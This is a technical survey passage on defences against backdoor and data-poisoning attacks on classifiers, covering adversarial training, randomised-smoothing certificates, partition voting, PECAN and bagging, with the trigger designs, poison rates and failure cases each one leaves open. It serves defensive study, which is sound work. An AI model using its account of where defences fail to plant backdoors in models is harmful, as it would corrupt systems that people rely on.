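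Defending against a trigger near the limit also calls for a budget larger than the trigger itself. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, studied an attacker who changes training pictures by up to $\epsilon$ and leaves the labels correct, aiming to make the trained network fragile without planting a particular trigger. They prove that adversarial training with a budget of $\epsilon$ can then fail completely in a simple statistical model, and that $2\epsilon$ is always enough. The factor of two arises because the defender has only the altered copy of each picture, which can be up to $2\epsilon$ away from a picture within $\epsilon$ of the original.

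On CIFAR-10, with every training picture altered by up to 8/255, training with a defence budget of 8/255 produced a network that classified only 38% of pictures correctly under a test-time attack, compared with 51% after training on clean data. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 88%, compared with 82% after clean training, so checking only that accuracy would have missed the problem. Increasing the budget to 14/255 raised accuracy under attack to 53% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 80%.

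The white square is far beyond any of these budgets. Its norm can reach 5.2, while L2 budgets for CIFAR-10 are usually 0.5 to 1. Even at 2.0, the largest budget Gao and colleagues tried, the regions around a frog and the same frog with the square would not meet, because together they span only 4.0 of the 5.2 between the two images. The defender can't keep raising the budget, since large enough changes alter what a picture shows. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten "1" with a horizontal line added at the top, which a good classifier should no longer read as a "1".

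### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made networks easier to backdoor. They used a deliberately weak clean-label attack, which put a small patch in the corner of pictures from the target class. They poisoned 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images, or half of the class. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.9%. The success rate also rose from 17% to 67% on handwritten digits and from 4% to 65% on ImageNet.

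The effect held under many variations on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was 15% after ordinary training and 89% after adversarial training. With a one-pixel trigger, the rates were 31% and 70%. In the paper's supplement, an L2 budget gave the same 99.9% as the L-infinity one, and doubling the number of filters in the network made almost no difference. Weng and colleagues also varied the attack steps.

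The paper explains this by the features that adversarial training takes away. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint textures that predict the label well but that a tiny change can erase. An adversarially trained network has to rely on bolder features, and a white square is one of the boldest in the dataset. A change of 8/255 alters each of the square's colour values by about 3% of the full range, which leaves it easily recognisable. The meta-review from NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, favours a narrower reading than a general trade-off, namely that robust models use different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the label.

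This also explains why such a weak attack worked. Turner and colleagues had to perturb their clean-label images in advance to make the network use the trigger. Adversarial training perturbs every image in much the same way at every step, so the attacker doesn't need to.

Gao and colleagues repeated the clean-label patch attack and added three others: Turner and colleagues' attack, a blended Hello Kitty pattern and WaNet's warping. They found that adversarial training could stop all four, but no single set of permitted input changes worked against every attack.

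| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main triggers on CIFAR-10 | Corner patch | Corner patch, four-corner patch, blend, warp |
| Share of data poisoned | 5% in the main test | 0.5% for patches, 5% for blend and warp |
| Permitted changes | L-infinity, L2 | L-infinity, L2, spatial, perceptual |
| Network | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 |
| Patch, L-infinity up to 12/255 | 99.9% success at 8/255 | Success rises with the budget to 100% |
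| Patch, L-infinity 16/255 | 100% success, 63% clean accuracy | Near 0% success, about 70% clean accuracy |
| Patch, spatial changes | Not tested | 3% success, 84% clean accuracy |

The two studies agree on patches and ordinary L-infinity budgets. The main difference is that Weng and colleagues did not use changes that move pixels. An L-infinity change only tints the patch. Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial training works because bending a picture distorts the patch, and their example images show badly damaged patches.

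Against the blended trigger, by contrast, L-infinity training worked better than spatial training. With a budget of 4/255, it cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6% and left clean accuracy at 87.2%, while the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time after spatial training. Training with any of the four sets of permitted changes stopped the warping attack.

The small-norm argument doesn't explain why adversarial training worked against the blended trigger. In the 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues, the pattern has a weight of 10%, so it can change a colour value by up to 25/255, about six times the 4/255 budget that defeated it. The defence may have worked partly because the permitted changes can cancel more of this trigger than of some others. Changes of 4/255 can undo at least 16% of the blend at every pixel, but less than 2% of a white patch on a dark background. Adversarial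 training can therefore protect against triggers well outside its budget, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The larger budget that Gao and colleagues propose as the explanation cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because at the same budget of 16/255, Weng and colleagues' patch succeeded every time and Gao and colleagues' patch almost never did. Weng and colleagues also used ten times as much poison, and the networks differed. The amount of poison is a plausible cause, because in the journal version even spatial training failed against a dirty-label patch when 10% of the data were poisoned. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this. It matters little in practice, since a defender would hardly accept 63% or 70% clean accuracy when an undefended network reaches 90% or more.

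Weng and colleagues tried two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Each filter found about half of the poisoned images, and after retraining the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time. Their comparison with ordinary training used dirty-label poison, which is easier to filter, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Głuch and colleagues cite several other studies in which robustness to small changes came with greater vulnerability to backdoors.

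### Covering more than one kind of trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the matching set of permitted changes, so Gao and colleagues combine two sets. Their composite training first bends each picture in the way that raises the loss most, then applies the L-infinity change that most raises the loss on the bent picture. Both changes are kept small, with limits of 0.025 for the bending and 2/255 for the colour values.

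On CIFAR-10, composite training reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and an attack that blends a random pattern into images still succeeded 23% of the time. Even when it works, composite training lowers accuracy much more than the filters and training methods described earlier, which usually lower it by a few points at most.

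Gao and colleagues report that anti-backdoor learning did much worse in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, with an average attack success rate of 61%. But they set its loss floor to zero, which makes the isolation loss the same as the ordinary loss. Li and colleagues had found that isolation without a floor picks out mostly clean images, so this comparison probably makes composite training look better than it is.

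The team also designed an attack against adversarial training. It makes small, optimised changes to 1% of the training images so that a network trained on them will respond to a patch. With changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 49% of the time after ordinary training and 2.5% after L-infinity training at 8/255. The low rate is weak evidence of safety, because a simpler attack, Weng and colleagues' plain patch, succeeded 89% of the time at the same poison share and defence budget, though on a different network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trigger whose success rate fell only from 98% to 90% after adversarial training, though the attacker also controlled the training process.

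### Random changes and mixed images

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for the worst change. Random changes take almost no computation, but they protect much less. The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for pairs of networks with similar clean accuracy.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Worst-case bending | 84.2% | 3.0% |
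| Patch | Random bending | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blend | Worst-case L-infinity change | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blend | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Stronger random changes weakened the backdoor more but also lowered clean accuracy. The strongest tested cut the blended trigger's success rate to 12.5% and clean accuracy to 79.4%. In the journal version, replacing a tenth of the worst-case change with a random one raised clean accuracy by one or two points and barely affected the defence. Replacing four tenths made the defence fail in most cases.

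Other methods that need little compute combine pairs of training images. Mixup averages two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% frog and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label by area. Suppose CutMix takes a rectangle containing the white square from a poisoned frog labeled "airplane" and pastes it over a quarter of a truck image. The new label is 25% "airplane" and 75% "truck", so the square becomes a less reliable sign of an airplane.

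Earlier work had reported that both methods remove backdoors to some extent. Gao and colleagues found that the methods weakened the clean-label patch attack but were far from satisfactory against the dirty-label one. This is expected, because even a weakened trigger is still the only thing in a mislabelled frog image that points to "airplane". Mixing images is a reasonable addition to another defence, but someone who can't rule out false labels shouldn't rely on it alone.

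### Objects, words and warps

Limiting the norm of the change makes sense only when a trigger is a small addition to an otherwise unchanged input. Smoothing certificates, covered in the next section, depend on the same condition.

A real object used as a trigger, such as a pair of glasses, is not a single pattern $t$ with a small norm, because it changes many pixels and changes them differently in every photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also point to triggers that occur in unaltered inputs, such as a car in a rare colour. They built a text classifier that rated every film review containing a certain name as positive. An honest reviewer can write such a review, and then there is no original version to measure a distance from. Even when an attacker inserts the name, a limit on changes to colour values doesn't apply to text.

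Warps break the condition less obviously, because they look tiny. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a sharp vertical edge between black and white from top to bottom. Moving that edge sideways by one pixel completely changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, so the change has a norm of $\sqrt{96}$, about 9.8. That is nearly twice the norm of the white square, for a shift that few people would notice. A spatial budget counts the same shift as a small movement, so it is the natural choice against warps. WaNet's warp was also fragile under the other permitted sets, but an attacker can choose a different warp.

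## Certifying predictions by adding noise to the training data

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing gives the defender proof that it has stopped a trigger, but only for small changes. The defender adds random noise many times, takes a vote on the resulting predictions, and uses the margin of the vote to calculate how large a change is guaranteed to leave the outcome the same.

### Smoothing a single input

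Researchers first used this method against changes made to an input at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ changes every colour value independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often. In practice the defender uses a sample of noisy copies to estimate the probability of each class.

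Suppose $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "frog". An attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share $p_A$ of the vote, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share for the winning class falls to

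$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that $\Phi(1.28)\approx 0.9$. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share $p_B$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

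On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of norm 0.5, and for 12% against changes of norm 3.0. Certifying against larger changes requires more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% in the first setting to 44% in the second.

Smoothing the test input does not remove a backdoor. A network trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifies an image of a frog with a white square as an airplane. If it does the same for 90% of the noisy copies of that image, the certificate guarantees the label the attacker chose.

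### Treating training and prediction as one function

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be the whole process of training a network on a training set and returning its prediction for a test input. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, joined the training images, their labels and the test image into one long list of values and added noise to all of it. Labels are categories, so Gaussian noise doesn't suit them. Instead, they kept each value in the list with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with a different one. The resulting certificate holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of values, however large each change is.

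Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten ones and sevens, with black-and-white pixels, 100 training images and 10,000 small networks. The method certified correct answers for 36% of test images when an attacker could change any two pixels or labels. Even the smallest dirty-label backdoor requires three changes: one trigger pixel in one training image, that image's false label, and the same pixel in the test image. They concluded that certification was possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effect.

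Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, restrict the noise to the images, which allows them to use Gaussian noise and the formula above. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise to every image in every copy. Leave the labels as they are.
2. Train one network on each copy.
3. Compute a hash of each trained network's file (a short code determined by the file's contents), use it as a random seed to draw one noise vector, and store that vector with the network.
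4. Add each network's stored noise vector to the test input, let the network classify the result, and count the votes.
5. Calculate a lower limit for the winner's true share and an upper limit for the runner-up's. If the resulting certificate covers the assumed attack, return the winning class, and otherwise abstain.

The third step adds noise to test inputs because networks trained only on noisy images do poorly on clean ones. Drawing new random noise for each input would weaken the bound, so the noise is determined by the network's own file. It then counts as part of the network and leaves the bound unchanged. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised certified accuracy for small triggers from around 20% to around 80%.

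### The certificate and its worst case

Imagine all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images joined end to end into a single vector of 153.6 million colour values. If the attacker changes image $i$ by $\delta_i$, the length of the total change is the square root of the summed squared norms. The noise has the same standard deviation in every coordinate, so the argument for a single picture applies to this vector as well. The prediction cannot change if

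$$\sqrt{\sum_{i}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The certificate compares two sets of networks on the same test input. One set trained on the poisoned data, the other on the same data without the triggers, and both give the same answer. The trigger on the test input can be of any size, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. If the attacker adds one pattern $\delta$ to $r$ training images, the condition becomes

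$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.2$, a winner's share of 0.9 and a runner-up's share of 0.1, the limit is about 0.256 for one poisoned image, 0.036 per image for 50, and 0.011 per image for 500.

A wider margin helps only up to a point, because the defender estimates the shares from a limited number of networks. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, a small fraction of possible networks might disagree without appearing in the sample. At an error rate of 0.001, the defender can conclude only that the winner's true share is at least $0.001^{1/1000}\approx 0.993$, which limits the total change they can certify against to about 0.49. Training 10,000 networks would raise this limit to about 0.64.

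The running example is far outside these limits. The white square has a norm of up to 5.2 and appears in 500 images, so the total change can reach $5.2\times\sqrt{500}$, or about 116. To certify a prediction against a change that large with 1,000 unanimous networks, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 47 on colour values that range from 0 to 1, which would make the images unrecognisable.

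A better proof alone cannot raise the limit, because Weber and colleagues show that for any larger total change, there is a training procedure that produces exactly the observed vote shares and still changes its prediction. This procedure is like the flat-boundary classifier, but its boundary is in the space of training sets. Real training procedures are probably more robust, so a prediction may withstand a much larger trigger than its certificate covers. To certify more, the defender would need a clearer vote, a different kind of noise or some knowledge of how training responds to changes in the data.

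Weber and colleagues also derive a bound for uniform noise, but Gaussian noise gives a better one. If uniform noise moves each value within a range of width 1, it cannot certify anything against a trigger that changes some value by more than 1, because no noisy version of the clean data could also be a noisy version of the triggered data.

### Experiments with very small triggers

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small part of each dataset, using 0.1% of the MNIST handwritten digits (60 images), 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) and 1% of ImageNette. They trained 1,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette. The triggers were a single pixel, four pixels and a faint noise pattern over the whole image, each with a norm of 0.1. The white square's norm can be 52 times as large.

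The table gives accuracy in percent, as ranges over the three triggers. The first two rows cover test images without a trigger. The other rows cover only triggered test images on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended network, so an undefended network would score zero on them. The sphere defence reduces the data to fewer dimensions and removes outliers.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
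|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 92.7–92.9 | 59.4–60.5 | 93.0–94.8 |
| Clean accuracy, RAB | 92.6 | 56.7–56.8 | 91.5–91.8 |
| Triggered images, RAB, certified | 23.1–24.1 | 24.1–24.5 | 9.2–15.9 |
| Triggered images, RAB, measured | 39.6–41.2 | 42.8–42.9 | 29.9–38.6 |
| Triggered images, activation clustering | 56.9–64.3 | 27.4–31.4 | 44.7–54.2 |
| Triggered images, spectral signatures | 2.8–3.4 | 28.0–31.4 | 18.4–52.8 |
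| Triggered images, sphere defence | 1.8–3.1 | 15.0–16.5 | 29.6–42.1 |

RAB did best on CIFAR-10, while activation clustering did better on MNIST and ImageNette. The comparison probably understates how well the filters work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because they are meant to detect groups of unusual examples within a class, and 50 or 60 images leave only about five or six per class.

The certificates also hold for only a few poisoned images. When $\sigma=0.2$ and the trigger has a norm of 0.1, a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks certifies a prediction against at most 24 images with the trigger, and a vote split 90 to 10 certifies it against at most six.

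Triggers this small may not be much of a threat anyway. In an appendix, Weber and colleagues tested networks trained with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each example. With a norm of 0.1 and 2% of the training data poisoned, one-pixel and blended triggers succeeded 13% to 14% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% of the time on MNIST. With a norm of 1.0 and 10% of the data poisoned, the three triggers they tested succeeded between 27% and 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. The private training may have weakened the attacks, but the smaller triggers were much less effective.

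RAB needs no sampling for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote of the most similar training examples, because Weber and colleagues showed how to calculate the vote shares under Gaussian noise exactly. This took about 2.5 seconds per input on the image datasets. On a dataset of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, RAB certified 33% to 42% of the successfully attacked inputs. With the three filters, the classifier labelled at most 10% of them correctly, but the filters normally use a network's internal activations, which this classifier doesn't have. Nearest-neighbour classification is much too simple for images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 19% and its certified accuracy was below 2%.

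### Attacks that the certificate does not cover

RAB compares two models trained with the same labels. In the running example, the certificate would compare the poisoned model with one trained on 500 images without the white square that are still falsely labeled "airplane". The second model should have no backdoor, but the certificate does not guarantee that this model's predictions are correct.

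This gap matters most for the label-only attacks described earlier. The total change to the images in these attacks is zero, so RAB's condition holds for any prediction where one class clearly scores highest. The certificate is then valid even though the backdoor remains.

Measuring the change to each image also assumes that every poisoned image is an altered version of a clean one. New images uploaded by an attacker have no original to compare against. The certificate therefore works better against an attacker who can slightly alter an existing dataset than against one who posts new images for a crawler to find.

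The defender must also assume values for $r$ and the trigger norm, or for the total change. If the real attack exceeds the assumption, the certificate gives no protection. The limit applies to the total change across the training set, so changing 500 images by 0.01 each counts the same as changing one image by 0.22. If an attacker poisons a fixed percentage of the data, making the training set 100 times as large reduces the allowed change per poisoned image to a tenth. Certificates that count altered examples, whatever the size of each change, do not require the defender to measure triggers.

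RAB also needs hundreds of training runs. Fine-tuning 1,000 networks on 50 images takes little compute, but if training on all of CIFAR-10 took one hour per network, training 1,000 networks would take about six weeks on a single machine. The defender can train them in parallel and reuse them for every test input. Starting from pretrained networks saves time, but the defender must then assume that those networks have no backdoor, because the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

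### Adding noise to the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect against false labels by randomising the labels themselves. For a task with two classes, they flip each training label with probability $q$, train, predict and take a vote. If the winning class has a share $p$, the prediction cannot change when an attacker flips up to

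$$r \;\le\; \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

labels. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote.

With $q=0.12$ and $p=0.9$, the formula gives about 0.34, so it does not certify even one flip. A useful certificate requires an almost unanimous vote. For example, certifying 23 flips at $q=0.0001$ requires showing that fewer than one vote in $10^{184}$ goes to the other class, which no sample of trained networks could establish.

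Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a much simpler classifier. They compute a fixed set of features $h(x)$ for every image and fit the labels to these by regularised least squares, a standard form of linear regression. If $X$ contains the training features and $y$ the labels, coded as 0 and 1, the score for a test input $x$ is

$$\alpha^{\top}y, \qquad \alpha = X\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}h(x)^{\top},$$

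where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least 0.5. Each training label enters the score with a fixed weight, so flipping labels requires no retraining. A standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, the Chernoff bound, then gives a guaranteed limit on $p$. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, whereas RAB's has a small chance of error from sampling.

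The method's strongest result is on Dogfish, a dog-versus-fish classification task with 1,800 training images. Without the defence, an attacker could change the prediction for more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 labels, chosen separately for each image. With $q=0.0001$, the method certified correct answers for 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips.

On CIFAR-10, with $q=0.12$ and a multi-class version of the bound, the method certified correct answers for half of the test images against 175 flips. Certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, for up to 427 flips (0.85% of the training set), which is fewer than the 500 made by the attacker in the running example.

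The features must come from a source that the attacker's labels cannot influence. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues learned them from the images without labels, and for Dogfish they used a network trained on other ImageNet classes. The simple classifier loses some accuracy. On handwritten ones and sevens, it reached 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also protects against clean-label attacks, because altering an image until its features no longer match its label is similar to changing the label. Their proof does not support this, because it applies only when the features of every training image stay fixed, and adding a trigger changes them.

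Neither certificate covers the ordinary dirty-label attack, which changes both images and labels. Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that other kinds of noise would give certificates against other kinds of poisoning. Wang and colleagues had already added noise to images and labels together, but certified predictions against only a few changes. Weber and colleagues leave a combined method to future work and expect it to require substantial extensions of both approaches.

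### Newer certificates

Two papers from 2025 criticise using the same noise everywhere. *Cert-SSB* (2025) points out that a single noise level implicitly treats all inputs as equally far from the boundary between classes. An input near the boundary can lose its majority under noise that a more distant input would easily withstand, so the method fits the noise to each sample. Kato, Meguro and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*, make a similar argument for networks that classify graphs, where uniform noise over the whole dataset weakens the certificates. Better-chosen noise can widen the vote margin, but that does not mean it can deliver the several-hundredfold improvement that the white square would require.

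RAB guarantees that a triggered input gets the same answer with and without poisoned training images, but not that it gets the same answer as it would without the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies that the prediction for the triggered input after poisoned training equals the prediction for the original input after clean training.

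For the training part, it can use a procedure called DP-SGD. At each step, the program picks a small random batch, limits the size of each example's contribution to the parameter change and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test input. For each source of noise, a function called a privacy profile describes how much the probability of any outcome can change when an attacker alters the data. If $M(X)$ is the random result for data $X$ and $X'$ is an altered version, the profile gives for every $\epsilon$ the smallest $\delta$ such that

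$$\Pr[M(X)\in B] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in B]+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $B$ and every permitted alteration. A computer combines the profiles of all the training steps and the test noise into one, from which it derives the certificate.

A rough calculation shows how poisoning and the test trigger share the budget. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 images on average, noise equal to three times the limit on each example's contribution, and ten passes over the data. The paper finds that each training step then behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise. Under that approximation, with $R$ training examples added or removed and a test trigger $t$, a winner with share $p_A$ stays ahead if

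$$(0.053R)^2+\left(\frac{\lVert t\rVert_2}{\sigma_{\text{test}}}\right)^2 < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big)^2.$$

If the winner has 99% of the vote and the training data is not poisoned, the certificate covers test triggers with a norm of up to $2.33\,\sigma_{\text{test}}$. This limit falls to $2.07\,\sigma_{\text{test}}$ with 20 changed examples and $0.93\,\sigma_{\text{test}}$ with 40, and beyond 43 the certificate covers no trigger. The added examples may contain anything and carry any label, so the certificate also covers false labels and newly uploaded pictures.

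The defender still has to train many networks to estimate the vote shares. The calculation must also cover $R+1$ cases, one for each way to split $R$ changes between additions and removals. The noise can lower accuracy.

Text requires a different kind of noise because no small Gaussian change turns one word into another. Some methods for language tasks add the noise to the model's weights instead. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes earlier backdoor certificates, including one for language tasks, as limited to simple training procedures, particular models or tasks, and narrowly defined attacks.

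## Certifying predictions by splitting the data or bounding the training run

Partition aggregation limits the effect of poisoned data without adding noise, so it works for text as well as images. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned example can influence only the model that trained on it. The resulting certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same for up to a certain number of changed examples, however large each change is.

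### Splitting, training and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give the procedure:

1. Compute a hash of every training example, a whole number that depends only on the example itself. Divide it by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give the test input to all $k$ models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

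Each example's hash must not depend on the other examples. If the defender assigned images to parts in order of file name, an attacker could add one file at the start and move every other image into a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. Training on the same part must also produce the same model every time, so they sort each part and fix the random seed.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, this vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap between them by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

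$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ in the fixed order, and so wins a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 140 of 250 models vote "frog", 60 vote "airplane" and 50 vote for other classes. With 40 changes, the attacker can tie the two leading classes at 100 votes each. The prediction therefore tolerates 40 changes if ties go to "frog" and 39 if they go to "airplane". Altering an image counts as two changes, because its hash can change and move it from one part to another. The same vote therefore tolerates 20 or 19 altered images, respectively.

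A defender who has only the poisoned dataset can still use this certificate. If a prediction is certified against 39 changes, training on any dataset within 39 changes of the poisoned one gives the same prediction. That includes the unknown clean dataset, as long as the attacker made at most 39 changes.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which the method still certifies correct answers for half of the test images.

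| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
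| German road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among $k$ models can never tolerate more than $k/2$ changes, so large certificates require many models, each trained on less data. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, where 3,000 networks that are each right only half the time reach 93% accuracy together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls so quickly that the median certificate is smaller with 250 models than with 50. Even 50 models reach only 70% accuracy, while an undefended network reaches 90% or more. However, training takes little compute because each model trains only on its own part of the data. All 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

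The attacker in the running example altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. To certify against that many, the defender would need a unanimous vote of at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images.

With 50 models, each part would contain about ten images with the white square. If every model learned the backdoor, all 50 would label a triggered frog "airplane", and the formula would give a certificate of 25 changes, the largest possible. That certificate would be valid but useless, because the clean dataset is 1,000 changes away.

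### Triggers that work without poisoned data

Like RAB's certificate, this one compares two ensembles on the same test input. A picture of a frog with a white square gets the label that models trained on clean data would give the same picture, square included. That label is usually "frog", because those models have learned nothing about the square. Voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data, as Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A pasted tennis ball breaks this assumption, because it can change the prediction of an unpoisoned network.

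A malware experiment in *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) shows how much the assumption can matter. The dataset contained 600,000 programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of them and disguised malware at test time by changing up to three features. The defender split the data among 3,000 models. Partition voting still labelled 34% of the triggered malware harmless, with certificates large enough to cover all the poison. An ensemble trained on clean data would therefore have given the same wrong answers, so the feature changes alone were enough to disguise these programs.

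PECAN closes this gap by also checking each model against changes to the test input. The defender specifies which changes a trigger may make, such as altering three features or covering a patch of a certain size. For each model, an existing verification method tries to prove that no such change would alter the model's answer. CROWN-IBP, one such method, calculates the range of values each neuron could take under the permitted changes. If the proof fails, the model abstains.

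The final certificate treats every abstaining model as if the attacker controlled it. Let $N_1$ be the number of verified votes for the winner, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. The prediction tolerates

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - \mathbb{1}[\text{runner-up wins ties}]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions, combined with any permitted trigger. If the number above the line is negative, there is no certificate at all. Suppose that in the vote of 140 to 60, verification fails for 20 of the winner's models and 10 of the runner-up's. Then $N_1 = 120$, $N_2 = 50$ and $N_3 = 30$, and the certificate falls from 40 changes to 20 if the winner wins ties. In return, it now guarantees the label that a cleanly trained ensemble would give to the picture *without* the trigger.

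Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on malware, handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10's images of airplanes and birds. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of each image set, using 4-by-4-pixel patches on the digits and 8-by-8-pixel patches on the airplanes and birds. PECAN cut the average attack success rate from 90.2% to 0.7% on the images and from 66.4% to 2.2% on the malware.

Much of this success comes from abstaining. PECAN gave no answer for 77% of triggered airplane and bird images and 24% of clean ones. On malware, it abstained on 68% of triggered programs and 56% of the clean test set. When the researchers made it answer every time, 25% of the triggered malware evaded detection. The digit results are weak evidence about the added check, because the best setting there made PECAN identical to ordinary partition voting.

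Verification also limits model size. With CROWN-IBP, PECAN works only with simple networks. A more precise verifier took 42 minutes to check one picture from a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 larger networks. Verifying patches is easier and allowed a network about the size of ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

### Random bags and flipped pixels

Bagging is an older way to build an ensemble. The defender trains each model on a "bag" of $m$ examples drawn at random from the $N$ training examples, with repetition allowed. If the attacker has altered $r$ examples, the chance that a bag contains none of them is

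$$\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{m}.$$

With bags of 100 examples and 0.53% of the data poisoned, 59% of bags are clean. If the models trained on those bags vote almost unanimously for one label, that label wins even if every other model votes as the attacker wants. At about 0.69%, half of the bags contain poison and the guarantee disappears. Results on MNIST fit this calculation. Bagging certified correct answers for 61% of test images when the attacker could alter 0.53% of the training set, and for none at 0.83%. As with RAB, the certificate has a small chance of error because it relies on sampling.

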